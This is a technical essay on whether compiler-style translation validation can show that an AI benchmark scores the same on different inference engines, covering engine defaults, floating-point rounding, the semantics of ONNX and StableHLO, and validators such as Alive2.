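# Can translation validation certify that an AI evaluation means the same on every inference engine?

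## What has to stay the same when a test changes engines

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do by scoring its replies to a set of tasks. The evaluation specification is the written definition of the test's items, prompt template, decoding settings, output limit, answer extraction and scoring rule. A program called the harness reads the specification, sends requests to the model and scores the replies. The model runs inside an inference engine, which loads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and generates text. vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp are well-known engines, and *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 engines in January 2026.

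People often write a specification once and run it on whichever engine they have. Pape and colleagues found score gaps of up to 16.6 percentage points between engines that ran the same model on the same hardware, though ideally there would be none.

A compiler translates a program, usually in several stages, into code that a particular machine can run, and any stage can introduce a mistake. Translation validation checks each compilation individually by proving that the output program kept the meaning of the input program. Moving an evaluation to another engine is also a kind of translation. But before anyone can apply the technique to evaluations, they have to define what a test "means" when its results depend on rounded arithmetic and sometimes on random draws.

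### From a question to a score

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems with 1,319 test questions. In the first, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The question is how much she makes a day. *GSM8K*, a page in the documentation of the EvalScope harness, gives the worked solution as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs and 9 × 2 = 18 dollars. The item consists of the question and the target, 18.

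A prompt template turns the item into the text the model receives. *Your First Task*, the tutorial for lm-evaluation-harness, another widely used harness, contains a short GSM8K specification whose template puts "Question:" before the item's text and "Answer:" after it. EvalScope's template contains instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and by default four solved examples come first. These templates make different tests from the same item, so the specification should include the exact template, including its spaces.

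Next, a tokenizer, which comes with the model, cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a whole number, its token ID. A chat model's prompt also needs a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Either the harness or the engine can apply the template and tokenize the prompt. According to SGLang's *Sampling Parameters*, that engine accepts a prompt as text or as token IDs. If the harness sends IDs, it determines most of what the model will receive. If it sends text, the engine's code may add to it. Pape and colleagues applied the chat template themselves and switched on the raw mode of Ollama, an engine for running models locally, but Ollama still added an extra beginning-of-sequence token before the prompt.

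The request also carries settings. The tutorial's specification turns random sampling off and ends the reply at the first blank line, which would cut short a model that puts blank lines between its steps. It sets no output limit, although lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lists a maximum number of generated tokens among the settings a specification can hold. When neither the specification nor the harness supplies a value, the engine's default applies, which is 128 tokens in SGLang. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 4.85% on GSM8K with a 128-token limit, because nearly every reply broke off at the limit, and 93.18% with a 1,024-token limit.

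Other defaults differ too. vLLM uses a temperature of 1.0 unless its sampling settings specify another value, whereas SGLang by default first checks the model's configuration file. Both leave the repetition penalty at 1.0, which has no effect, but Ollama sets it to 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. A maths solution has to repeat its numbers, and Pape and colleagues found that Ollama's default badly damages step-by-step reasoning.

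The forward pass then takes all token IDs so far and returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary, a number that is higher for tokens more likely to come next. Here the specification needs to fix only the choice of model and perhaps the number format. The engine determines which GPU programs (kernels) do the arithmetic, in what order they add numbers, which requests they process together and which earlier results they reuse.

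From the logits the engine chooses one token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit, and it is what temperature zero normally means. Random sampling first turns the logits z into probabilities,

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum over all tokens j,

and then draws a token at random with those probabilities. T is the temperature; a higher value flattens the distribution. The specification names the method and the engine carries it out, which leaves a gap in one case. If two tokens have exactly the same logit, "take the highest" does not determine the answer. Pape and colleagues report that PyTorch, the library under many engines, then takes the token with the lowest ID, while in the engine LMDeploy the choice depends on a race between parallel computations.

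The engine appends each chosen token to the input, runs another forward pass, and repeats until it reaches a stop string, an end-of-text token or the token limit. vLLM returns the text, its token IDs and the reason generation stopped, so a harness can distinguish a finished reply from a truncated one.

The remaining step is string handling. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* describes how a pattern extracts the answer from the text before scoring. One of its example patterns matches the words "The answer is" followed by digits, full stops or commas. From a reply that ends "The answer is 18.", it extracts "18." with the full stop, which then fails a strict comparison with "18". A second pattern on the same page avoids this by requiring the match to end in a digit. Neither pattern matches "The answer is $18". Verma scored one saved set of GSM8K replies with three plausible extraction rules and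 got 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. These large differences are unrelated to the engine, because the same text under the same rule always gets the same score.

The diagram in lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* runs from dataset to results in eight boxes, and the engine is a single box in the middle called "Model". A careful specification can define everything else exactly, including the settings that go into that box, but it cannot define the arithmetic inside it exactly.

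### Why two correct engines compute different numbers

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds whatever does not fit. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, the binary digits after the leading 1. Counting the leading 1, each number has eight significant binary digits, enough to represent every whole number up to 256. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers.

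Now add 256, 1 and 1. Adding from the left, the first step should give 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for such a tie picks the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, and that is 256. The second 1 disappears in the same way. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which the format can hold. Hence

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Neither engine has a bug if one gets 256 and the other 258. Each has rounded every step correctly.

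Number formats with more bits reduce the effect but don't remove it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders and get results that differ in their last bits, even in float32, a 32-bit format. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example, in which a script shuffled and summed eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, although their true sum is zero.

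A forward pass contains many reductions, which are operations that combine many numbers into one. In a matrix multiplication, for example, each entry of the result is a long sum. Engines compute these sums differently. An engine can keep the running total in float32 and round only at the end, which in the example gives 258 in either order. In Pape and colleagues' tests, all models ran in a 16-bit format, but llama.cpp and Ollama kept their intermediate sums in 32 bits, which alone introduced rounding differences from pure 16-bit execution.

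A GPU usually adds numbers in the same order each time it repeats a calculation. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. But the result for one row changed when they computed it alone instead of with 2,047 others, because the library may divide the sums differently for a different batch size. A user of a busy server can't control the batch size. Two engines with different kernels may also add in different orders, even when each handles one request at a time.

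### How one token changes the rest

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the highest logit stays the highest. Whether it does depends on the top-two margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logit. Yuan and colleagues show a case where this margin was too small. Two bfloat16 runs of the same question had produced the same text up to some point. In the first run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Accumulated rounding had changed the probability of "know" by about three percentage points.

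After such a step, the two runs differ by more than rounding. Each feeds its own token back into the model, so the next forward pass starts from a different input, and there is no reason to expect the texts to converge again. In Janet's case, one reply might begin with the eggs she sells and the other with the eggs she eats. Both may well reach 18, but one may also make an arithmetic mistake, hit the output limit, or end in a sentence that the extraction pattern misses. Longer replies have more steps at which the runs can diverge. For models that write out long chains of reasoning, Yuan and colleagues measured differences in reply length of up to 9,000 tokens under greedy decoding when only the GPUs and the batch size changed.

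Random sampling has a similar weakness. The engine draws a random number and picks the token whose share of the probability contains it. A small change in the logits moves the borders between shares, so a draw close to a border can select a different token even with the same random seed.

### Eight meanings of "the same"

Two engines can agree in several senses. The table lists these roughly from strict to loose, and each example is a case where engines agree in one sense but not in another higher in the table.

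| Notion | What has to agree | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | All logits and all output tokens, bit for bit | (The strictest notion) |
| Refinement | Every result of the engine is one that the specification allows | Two tokens tie for the highest logit. One engine takes the first and the other the second, and the specification allows both |
| Equality in exact arithmetic | The formulas, if nobody rounded | (256 + 1) + 1 and 256 + (1 + 1) |
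| Logits within a tolerance | Each logit, up to a stated error | One engine replaces a function by a close approximation, so the formulas differ, but no logit moves by more than 0.01 |
| Identical tokens | The token IDs of the reply | One engine doubles every logit. The numbers are far apart, and greedy decoding still picks the same tokens |
| Identical output distribution | The probability of every possible reply | Both engines give "know" 70% and "have" 30%, but they use the random number differently and draw different tokens |
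| Score equivalence | The benchmark scores, within a margin fixed in advance | One engine fails only on Janet's question and the other only on the next one. Both score 1,318 out of 1,319 |
| Same ranking of models | The order of the models by score | The second engine costs every model five points |

Refinement comes from compiler research and, unlike related notions, has a direction, so one behaviour can refine another without the reverse being true. Suppose that two engines compute the same logits and that two tokens tie. PyTorch always takes the token with the lower ID, while LMDeploy may take either. PyTorch's rule refines LMDeploy's behaviour because LMDeploy could have made the same choice. LMDeploy's behaviour does not refine PyTorch's, since it sometimes takes the token with the higher ID.

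Identical bits imply identical tokens, and identical tokens imply identical scores as long as the extraction and scoring rules stay the same. Elsewhere, a notion may not imply those below it, and this matters most for equality in exact arithmetic. In Janet's question, suppose the reply has reached "16 − 3 − 4 =". Let the logit of "9" be the sum of 256, 1 and 1, and let the logit of "8" be 256. An engine that adds the ones first gets 258 for "9", so it writes 9 and ends with 18 dollars. An engine that adds from the left rounds each sum back to 256, which ties with "8". If it breaks ties by the lowest token ID, and "8" has the lower ID, it writes 8 and ends with 16 dollars. A proof that both engines implement the same formula would be valid, but one of them would still fail the question. Checking that their logits agree to within 2 would not have caught the failure either.

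The numbers in this example are larger than typical logits, but smaller logits can tie too. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so two logits that differ by less than that can round to the same value. Ties also occur in real runs. When Pape and colleagues replaced LMDeploy's tie-breaking rule with PyTorch's, one model's score changed on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

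A loose requirement, such as a stable average score, can be met even when many individual outputs change. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with and without prefix caching, a technique that reuses earlier computation when prompts begin alike. The text differed on 46.9% of the prompts, but average accuracy changed by only 0.10 percentage points, because about 1.5% of the answers went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. These changes probably don't matter when measuring how good the model is at maths, but they do when testing whether it gives a dangerous answer to one particular prompt.

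The ranking of models can change even when their scores change only slightly. Pape and colleagues compared the order of their models on each engine with the order on Hugging Face transformers, their reference implementation, and found it unchanged in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. They call this unsurprising, since large gaps separated most of the models. The exception was GPQA on LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B led DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B by 35.86% to 33.33% on transformers but trailed it by 35.35% to 35.86% on LMDeploy, because Qwen3 answered one fewer question correctly and the DeepSeek model answered five more. With a margin of three points, each model's two scores would count as equivalent even though the ranking changed.

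### Verma's three levels

The notion of sameness a test needs depends on how people will use the result. Verma's book sorts these uses into three levels of reproducibility.

The strictest is bitwise replay, which requires identical token IDs or output bytes. Verma intends it for forensic audits, for finding the change that introduced a bug, and for replaying recorded model runs where later steps depend on the exact text. Despite its name, it is a weaker requirement than identical bits in the table, because two engines may compute different logits and still pass if every token is the same. It still requires a record of all software versions, the hardware, the cache state, and the other requests in the batch. Verma warns that a complete record makes differences traceable but does not guarantee equality. Some of the controls also slow inference. In one of his benchmarks, switching off CUDA graphs,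 which let the GPU run a recorded sequence of operations in one go, reduced throughput by 38%.

Task-level reproducibility allows the wording of answers to change as long as correctness, safety or another chosen outcome stays within a tolerance. In a paired test, both versions answer the same items, and the evaluator counts how many answers went from right to wrong, how many went from wrong to right, and the net change. Verma recommends this level for changes to a system in production, and moving a model to a new engine is such a change.

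Statistical reproducibility is the appropriate level for research claims and for evaluations that use random sampling. It requires a metric to agree within a declared interval across repeated runs, random seeds or subsets of the data. This is weaker than requiring an identical output distribution, because two engines can have the same average score even if one writes replies twice as long.

Task-level and statistical reproducibility are thus both forms of score equivalence, the first on matched items and the second on aggregates. Verma wants evaluators to name the level and its test before the run. His levels do not include refinement or equality in exact arithmetic. All three of his tests compare outputs for only the prompts that were run, whereas a compiler proof is about the program and covers every input.

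## What ONNX and MLIR-based formats promise about results

To prove something about every input, a verifier needs a program whose meaning is written down. For neural networks, the natural candidates are exchange formats such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) and StableHLO, which are widely used to save a model in one piece of software and run it in another. If every inference engine read the same ONNX file, that file could serve as the source program, and a validator could check each engine against it. The strength of that check would depend on how much of the result the format's specification determines.

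### What an ONNX file contains

An ONNX file stores a calculation as a graph. Each node applies one operator, such as addition or matrix multiplication, to tensors, which are numeric arrays with any number of dimensions. The ONNX specification forbids cycles and requires the file to list each node after the nodes it depends on. The graph also gives the types and shapes of the model's inputs and outputs and holds the trained weights as named constants, though large weights can be stored in a separate file.

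ONNX defines its operators in numbered operator sets, and every file names the versions it uses. A runtime, the software that executes the file, must support all operators in those sets or reject the model. Under ONNX's versioning rules, contributors who change what an operator does must publish the changed operator in a new set. For example, ONNX's Python code has one implementation of the padding operator for sets 11 to 17 and another for sets from 18 on. An old file therefore keeps its meaning, except that contributors may, without a new version, clarify an ambiguity to match what most runtimes already do.

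The ONNX specification treats a model without random operators as a stateless function, which should return the same output whenever it receives the same input. But it lets each runtime choose how to execute the model, such as by interpreting the graph, translating it into code or running it on dedicated hardware. It sets no limit on how far the outputs of two runtimes may differ.

### What the operators leave open

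Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. ONNX's *MatMul* defines this operation in one sentence, as a matrix product that behaves like `numpy.matmul` from the Python library NumPy. It lists eight permitted number formats, including float16 and bfloat16, but does not specify the precision of the running total or the order of the additions. The reference to NumPy doesn't determine the order either, because NumPy usually computes such products with whatever linear-algebra library comes with the installation.

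ONNX's *Gemm* covers a more general product,

Y = αA′B′ + βC,

where A′ and B′ are the input matrices, transposed if the file asks for it, and α and β are plain numbers. Version 29 adds that C does not contribute when β is zero. This settles a real edge case. If C contains infinity, ordinary floating-point rules make 0 × ∞ "not a number", so a runtime that carried out the multiplication would spoil the result. The definition still leaves open whether a runtime should round A′B′ to 16 bits before it adds βC.

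Since version 29, Gemm has also been what ONNX calls a function, an operator defined in terms of simpler operators. ONNX treats this definition as a default that a runtime may replace with its own optimised kernel, even though the definition looks like a source program for the operator.

Other standards go further. Data APIs' *Accuracy*, part of a standard for Python array libraries, requires elementwise addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to be correctly rounded. A faulty adder would violate that requirement, but the requirement does not determine the order of a sum, since both orders in the earlier 256 example round every step correctly. The TOSA specification from ML Platform, which defines a small set of tensor operators for many kinds of processor, lists "defined accuracy and compatibility constraints" among its aims. An ONNX working group is drafting a safety-related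 profile, SONNX, to remove ambiguities from the operators for uses such as aviation.

### How runtimes test themselves against ONNX

ONNX provides a reference evaluator, a Python program that executes a model and returns its outputs. According to the ONNX documentation, it can also return intermediate results, which helps developers find the node where another runtime starts to deviate. Users can replace the implementation of any operator with their own. The evaluator uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so its results contain rounding errors that depend on the order in which its code adds numbers. Its output can therefore be further from the exact value than the output being checked.

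Every runtime should run the ONNX backend test suite. Node tests run a single operator on some input and compare the output with an expected one, and model tests do the same for a whole model. ONNX describes the suite as one of two ways to define an operator's behaviour, alongside the documentation. The tolerance of the comparison is therefore arguably part of the operator's meaning, but the description of the suite does not specify one.

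The tests are also small. MatMul has seven examples, all with random float32 matrices, and each entry of the result sums at most four products. The longest sum in Gemm's examples has ten products. A language model's sums have thousands of terms, usually in a 16-bit format, and none of the examples listed for either operator uses a 16-bit format.

Developers have had to choose tolerances for their own tests. Most use a rule of the form

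|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|,

where a is the computed value, b the expected one, atol an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. ONNX's *Sample operator test code* checks the runtime ONNX Runtime with a NumPy function and passes no tolerance, so NumPy's strict default applies. The compiler TVM compares its results with ONNX Runtime's in Apache TVM's *test frontend onnx*. onnx-light's *test case* belongs to a separate project with its own backend tests, and its defaults match those of PyTorch 1.13.1's export tests in Debian's *onnx_test_common.py*. ONNX Runtime's developers set thresholds for each number format in onnxruntime's *Update tolerance of provider tests to fix flaky tests*, because a purely relative tolerance had caused frequent test failures.

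| Test | rtol | atol | Largest allowed error if the expected value is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX sample code | 0.0000001 | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Apache TVM | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.000012 |
| onnxruntime, float32 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00201 |
| onnx-light and PyTorch export | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.02 |
| onnxruntime, float16 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| onnxruntime, bfloat16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

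The relative tolerances span a factor of 100,000. Wider thresholds are reasonable for 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely, but these are wide enough to allow a different token. Suppose the last matrix multiplication should give two tokens the logits 20.125 and 20, neighbouring values in bfloat16. A runtime that swapped them would pass the bfloat16 test, and greedy decoding would pick the other token. The thresholds also mostly apply to single operators, while a language model chains hundreds of them, so passing every operator test does not bound the error in the final logits.

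### One product, two acceptable answers

Two conforming runtimes can give different results for a very small matrix product, such as the row (2048, 1, 1) times a column of three ones in float16. The exact answer is 2048 + 1 + 1 = 2050. Float16 can represent every whole number up to 2048, but only even numbers from there to 4096.

As in the 256 example, one runtime that adds from left to right loses both ones to rounding and returns 2048, while another that adds the two ones first returns 2050.

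Both runtimes have computed a matrix product in a permitted format, and MatMul's definition does not prescribe either order. Whether the first runtime conforms therefore depends on the test. Its answer of 2048 is off by 2, which passes under ONNX Runtime's float16 rule because the rule allows an error of 0.0025 + 0.001 × 2050 = 2.0525. The same answer would fail under the strict default in ONNX's sample code.

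Results can also differ when the file and software versions are the same. In *Difference in inference between pytorch model and exported onnx model*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user compared a PyTorch model with its exported ONNX version on several machines. The outputs were exactly equal on almost all of them, but on one they differed by up to 0.00001, although every machine had the same library and operator-set versions. Someone replied that different setups can use different algorithms internally, which may change the order of operations. This is one user's report and the differences are small, but it shows that the file and version numbers do not determine the exact outputs.

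### MLIR is a framework for many languages

Compilers translate a program from source to machine code through a series of intermediate representations (IRs), each more concrete than the last. Each of these steps is called lowering. MLIR (Multi-Level Intermediate Representation), part of the LLVM compiler project, is a framework for defining IRs.

MLIR supplies a common syntax and common tools, but the operations come from dialects, which are separately defined vocabularies of operations and types. One dialect might have an operation for a whole matrix multiplication, another might have loops and single additions, and a third might have instructions close to those of a GPU. A single file can mix several dialects. A reader who knows that a model is in MLIR can parse the file, much as with a document in XML, but the file's meaning depends on the dialects. A translation validator has revealed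 ambiguities even in MLIR's own definitions.

StableHLO defines its own tensor operations but takes functions and modules from MLIR. StableHLO programs sometimes also contain attributes and operations that the specification does not define. CHLO, a related set of higher-level operations, has no compatibility guarantee, so a producer has to lower it to StableHLO before saving a program that should remain readable.

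### What StableHLO says about accuracy

Frameworks such as TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch can produce StableHLO, and compilers such as XLA and IREE can read it. OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification* opens with a small example program that flattens a 28 × 28 image into 784 numbers, multiplies them by a weight matrix, adds ten bias values and replaces negative results with zero. In exact arithmetic, the inputs fully determine the output. When results are rounded, StableHLO currently "does not provide guarantees about numerical accuracy", although individual operations such as division follow IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic.

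The specification is more explicit than ONNX about reductions. An implementation may bracket the numbers in any way that keeps their original order, and it may insert the starting value (zero, for a sum) anywhere. Three numbers allow two bracketings, and ten allow 4,862. Matrix multiplication sums products in this way. For a sum of 4,096 products, the number of permitted bracketings has about 2,460 digits, though many of them give the same result.

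Refinement needs this kind of specification because it defines a set of allowed results that an implementation may choose from. For the sum of 2048, 1 and 1 in float16, the set contains 2048 and 2050, and a compiled program that produces either one refines the source program. A validator could check for refinement without requiring identical bits.

The rule can also exclude the exact answer. If the same numbers come in the sequence 1, 2048, 1, both bracketings give 2048. A kernel that added the two ones first would return 2050, which is exact, but it would violate the rule as written. GPU kernels often combine numbers that are far apart in the sequence, because many threads add in parallel. It is unclear whether OpenXLA would count this as an error, since it guarantees nothing about accuracy.

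StableHLO also offers some control over precision. A matrix multiplication can carry one of three settings, DEFAULT, HIGH or HIGHEST, whose exact meaning OpenXLA calls underspecified. Alternatively, the program can specify the formats for the rounded inputs and the running total, and whether some steps may use a lower precision. Hardware that does not support the requested combination should raise an error instead of silently using another. ONNX's MatMul has none of these settings. A float32 running total would give 2050 for both sequences above, but StableHLO still leaves open the bracketing, which also affects float32 sums.

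Three further freedoms matter for language models:

- Quantized models store weights as small integers. StableHLO recovers a number from a stored integer i as (i − zero point) × scale, so with a zero point of −30 and a scale of 0.1, a stored 10 stands for 4. Some hardware converts to floating point, calculates and converts back, while other hardware calculates with the integers throughout. For fully quantized operations, the specification leaves the choice to the implementation.
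- A random-number generator must return the same bits for the same starting state on one implementation, but two implementations may return different bits, even if the program names the algorithm. A fixed seed therefore doesn't make random sampling portable.
- A program can contain a "custom call" to an operation that only a particular implementation defines. A hand-written attention kernel could enter a program this way, and a validator would need a separate definition of what that kernel should compute.

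### Failures in the compilers

These gaps exist even when compilers work as intended, and real compilers also have bugs. In *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines Through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026), Qiu, Wang and colleagues built a testing tool called XCHECK and ran it on TVM, ONNX-MLIR (a compiler for ONNX models based on MLIR) and GeneSys (a compiler for hardware accelerators). The tool extracts constraints from documentation, compiler code and hardware specifications, then generates ONNX models that either satisfy all applicable constraints or violate a chosen one.

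XCHECK found 36 issues, and developers have fixed eight of them. Four existing testing tools missed 26 of the 36. In 21 cases the problem lay in the interaction between compiler and hardware. GeneSys, for instance, accepted as valid a model containing a tensor with about 3.6 × 10²¹ elements, then crashed trying to allocate memory for the tensor.

In these issues, a compiler crashes, rejects a valid model or accepts an invalid one. An evaluator would notice most of them, because a model that fails to compile produces no score. A compiled model that runs normally but returns wrong numbers is more dangerous for an evaluation, and checking that compilation succeeded does not detect it. The tool constructs unusual models to provoke errors, so the count of 36 is not a failure rate.

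Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GraphNet*, did compare numerical results. They collected about 2,700 computational graphs from real models and ran a selection of vision and language models on an NVIDIA H20 GPU, first uncompiled and then compiled. They tested CINN, PaddlePaddle's default compiler, and TorchInductor, PyTorch's default. Both compilers start from the framework's own graph, so the study is evidence about tensor compilers in general, not about ONNX or StableHLO.

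Their score combines speed with correctness. If no sample runs slower after compilation, it is

S = α^λ × 0.1^(1 − λ),

where λ is the share of samples that run correctly and α is their average speedup. If every compiled model ran twice as fast but half of them failed, S would be √2 × √0.1, or about 0.45. A sample counts as correct if its output matches the uncompiled output within a tolerance, which the researchers varied.

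For language models, both compilers scored poorly at the strictest tolerances but much better at slightly looser ones. The compiled programs were the same, so most of the apparent failures were small numerical deviations that fell within the looser tolerances. Relaxing the tolerances did not fix every failure. Some of CINN's vision samples deviated substantially even at the loosest numerical tolerance, and many of TorchInductor's vision samples did not compile at all.

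### What the file leaves out of a language-model test

Even a perfect specification of these operators would cover only part of an evaluation. An exported language model usually takes token IDs and returns logits, so the tokenizer and the chat template are outside the graph. ONNX lets a producer attach any key-value metadata, but the only standard keys are for the model's author and licence, so there is no standard place to store a chat template.

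The sampling loop is usually missing too. Because an ONNX inference model is a stateless function, the program that calls it has to choose each token, append it to the input and decide when to stop. StableHLO has a loop operation and a random-number generator, so an exporter could include the whole process, but exporters normally save only the forward pass. The temperature, repetition penalty and output limit are then set in the surrounding software.

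ONNX and StableHLO are designed to allow an unspecified batch size. An ONNX shape can contain a variable such as N in place of a number, and StableHLO uses a question mark for the same purpose, so one file can serve a single request or a batch of 2,048. Neither format records which requests a server processes together, although the Thinking Machines experiment showed that this can change the result for each of them.

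### Why the engines have no source program in common

vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp do not normally read ONNX or StableHLO, so what those formats promise about results does not normally apply to them. Developers usually publish a language model as a set of weights with a configuration file, which names the architecture and gives its dimensions, such as the number of layers. vLLM and SGLang look up the name, select their own Python implementation of that architecture and load the weights into it. llama.cpp uses the GGUF file format, which holds the weights and can include the tokenizer and chat template. It builds the forward pass in its own C++ code.

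The configuration file is not a program. Many models contain a normalisation step, which divides each number x(i) by the root mean square of the whole list and multiplies it by a learned weight w(i):

y(i) = w(i) × x(i) / √(mean of all x² + ε).

The configuration gives the small constant ε but not when to round, so two engines can both implement the formula correctly and get different results. Suppose an engine works in float32 up to the division and gets 1.00390625, the weight is 1.5, and the result has to be in bfloat16. If the engine rounds before multiplying, it gets 1 and then 1.5. If it multiplies first, it gets 1.505859375, which rounds to 1.5078125.

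Translation validation therefore has no compilation to check between two such engines. People wrote the model code in vLLM and llama.cpp separately, from descriptions of the architecture and from earlier code. An evaluator can choose a reference, as Pape and colleagues did with Hugging Face transformers, but the other engines still aren't translations of it. A verifier would have to prove that two independently written programs are equivalent, which is usually harder than checking a translation because their intermediate steps need not correspond. For example, one engine may merge three matrix multiplications that the other performs separately.

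Some engines partly share source code. vLLM and SGLang can fall back on the transformers code for some models, but they still substitute their own attention kernels. ONNX Runtime and TVM read the same ONNX file, so they have a shared source program, with all the freedom that its operators allow. Validation could also apply within a single engine. vLLM can pass its Python model code through PyTorch's compiler, and a validator could in principle compare the code before and after compilation. A proof of equivalence would connect vLLM's compiled kernels to vLLM's own model code, and llama.cpp would need a separate proof against a different source.

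## How translation validation proves that a compilation kept its meaning

Researchers developed translation validation on ordinary compilers from 1998 onwards, and in 2022 a tool called mlir-tv applied it to MLIR. The proofs work within limits, but whether they can show that an evaluation means the same on two engines depends on how the source program defines a sum.

### Checking each run instead of the compiler

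One way to get trustworthy compiled code is to prove once that the compiler keeps the meaning of every program it accepts. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes such a proof for CompCert, which compiles a large subset of C to assembly code for PowerPC processors. He wrote both the compiler and its proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covers all future compilations by CompCert, but not those by any other compiler.

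In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each compilation's result instead of verifying the whole compiler. They argued that verifying the compiler tends to freeze its design, because even a minor revision means redoing the proof. A validator reads only the source and the target, so it doesn't matter how the compiler got from one to the other. If the two match, their validator writes out a proof, which a much simpler program checks. If they don't, it produces a counterexample, a case in which the two programs behave differently.

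Pnueli and colleagues used the example of a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, to C. One small SIGNAL program reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, so the inputs 3 and 5 give 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. All the equations of a SIGNAL step hold at once, but the C code runs its statements one after another, so partway through a step its variables match no state of the SIGNAL program. Pnueli and colleagues therefore compare the programs only at one point near the end of each pass through the C code. The C code is correct if the SIGNAL program could also have produced every sequence of values that occurs at that point. This relation is called refinement, and comparing only at chosen points allows it to hold between programs with very different structures.

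Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, applied the method to GCC, a widely used C compiler, by comparing the program before and after each of its passes. In his main example, a loop computes g × i + 3 for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The optimised loop avoids the multiplication by keeping a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g each time. To show that the loops agree, the validator needs a relation that holds in every round, here r = g × i + 3. It holds at the start, where i is 0 and r is 3. If it holds in one round, it also holds in the next, because

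r + g = (g × i + 3) + g = g × (i + 1) + 3.

This covers any number of rounds without running the loop, but it depends on integer arithmetic. With rounded numbers, adding g a thousand times can give a different result from multiplying it by a thousand, in which case the same optimisation would change the output.

The validator was about 10,500 lines of code, roughly as much as one GCC pass. Necula ran it while compiling GCC itself (5,909 functions) and the Linux kernel (2,627 functions). Validating a pass took about four times as long as the pass itself. The bigger problem was false alarms, where the compilation was correct but the validator could not prove it. For some optimisations, about one function in ten raised a false alarm, and a person has to investigate each one.

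### One rewrite, checked with a solver

Later validators use an SMT solver for most of the reasoning. This is a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula about numbers, bits and arrays true. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents such a validator for the intermediate representation (IR) of LLVM, a compiler used for C, Rust, Swift and other languages.

Alive2 checks refinement. Let I be an input and O an output, and let N stand for all the choices that a program's definition leaves open. Leaving out memory and some other details, the target refines the source if, for every I and O,

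(there is an N′ with target(I, N′) = O) ⇒ (there is an N with source(I, N) = O).

The target program refines the source if the source could have returned anything that the target can return on the same input. A compiler may therefore remove choices but not add any. The one exception is undefined behaviour, where the source does something for which the language sets no rule, such as dividing by zero. The target may then do anything. Without undefined behaviour or open choices, refinement is the same as equality.

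In one LLVM bug that Lopes and colleagues describe, the source multiplies a by b, adds 0.0 and returns the result. LLVM removed the addition. Floating-point numbers have two zeros, +0 and −0, and (−0) + (+0) is +0, so the addition turns −0 into +0. The multiplication also had a flag that allows the sign of a zero to be ignored, so it may return either zero when the product is zero.

The check has three steps:

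1. **Encode both programs.** Let c be a × b, except that if the product is zero, c is +0 or −0 according to a free choice. The source returns c + (+0) and the target returns c. Each program has its own free choice.
2. **Negate the claim.** The solver looks for values of a and b and a choice for the target such that the target's output differs from the source's under both of the source's choices. It compares bits, because ordinary comparison treats the two zeros as equal.
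3. **Read the answer.** If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the rewrite is correct for all inputs.

Here a counterexample exists, for instance a = 0 and b = 1:

| Choice of zero for the product | Source returns | Target returns |
|---|---|---|
| +0 | +0 | +0 |
| −0 | +0 | −0 |

The rewrite is not a refinement because the target can return −0, which the source never returns. This could change the result of a later division, since 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞. Inserting the addition instead would be a refinement, because it only removes −0 as a possible result.

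If the source had added −0 instead, the solver would find no counterexample, because x + (−0) equals x for every number x, including both zeros. That result would be a proof for all pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in float32, which is too many for any test suite to try.

Rewrites that reorder a sum can fail even for integers. In another of the bugs, LLVM replaced a left-to-right sum of four 8-bit integers, a + b + c + d, with (a + c) + (b + d), which a processor can compute faster. For the inputs 100, −100, 100 and −100, the running total in the source never exceeds 100, but the rewritten code computes 100 + 100 = 200, which exceeds the 8-bit maximum of 127. The additions carried a flag that turns an overflow into what LLVM calls poison, a meaningless value that spreads to most calculations that use it, so the rewritten code returns poison where the source returns 0.

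Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. LLVM's developers run these tests all the time, and they seldom fail. But an ordinary test only compares the compiled code with a pattern a developer wrote, and that pattern can also be wrong.

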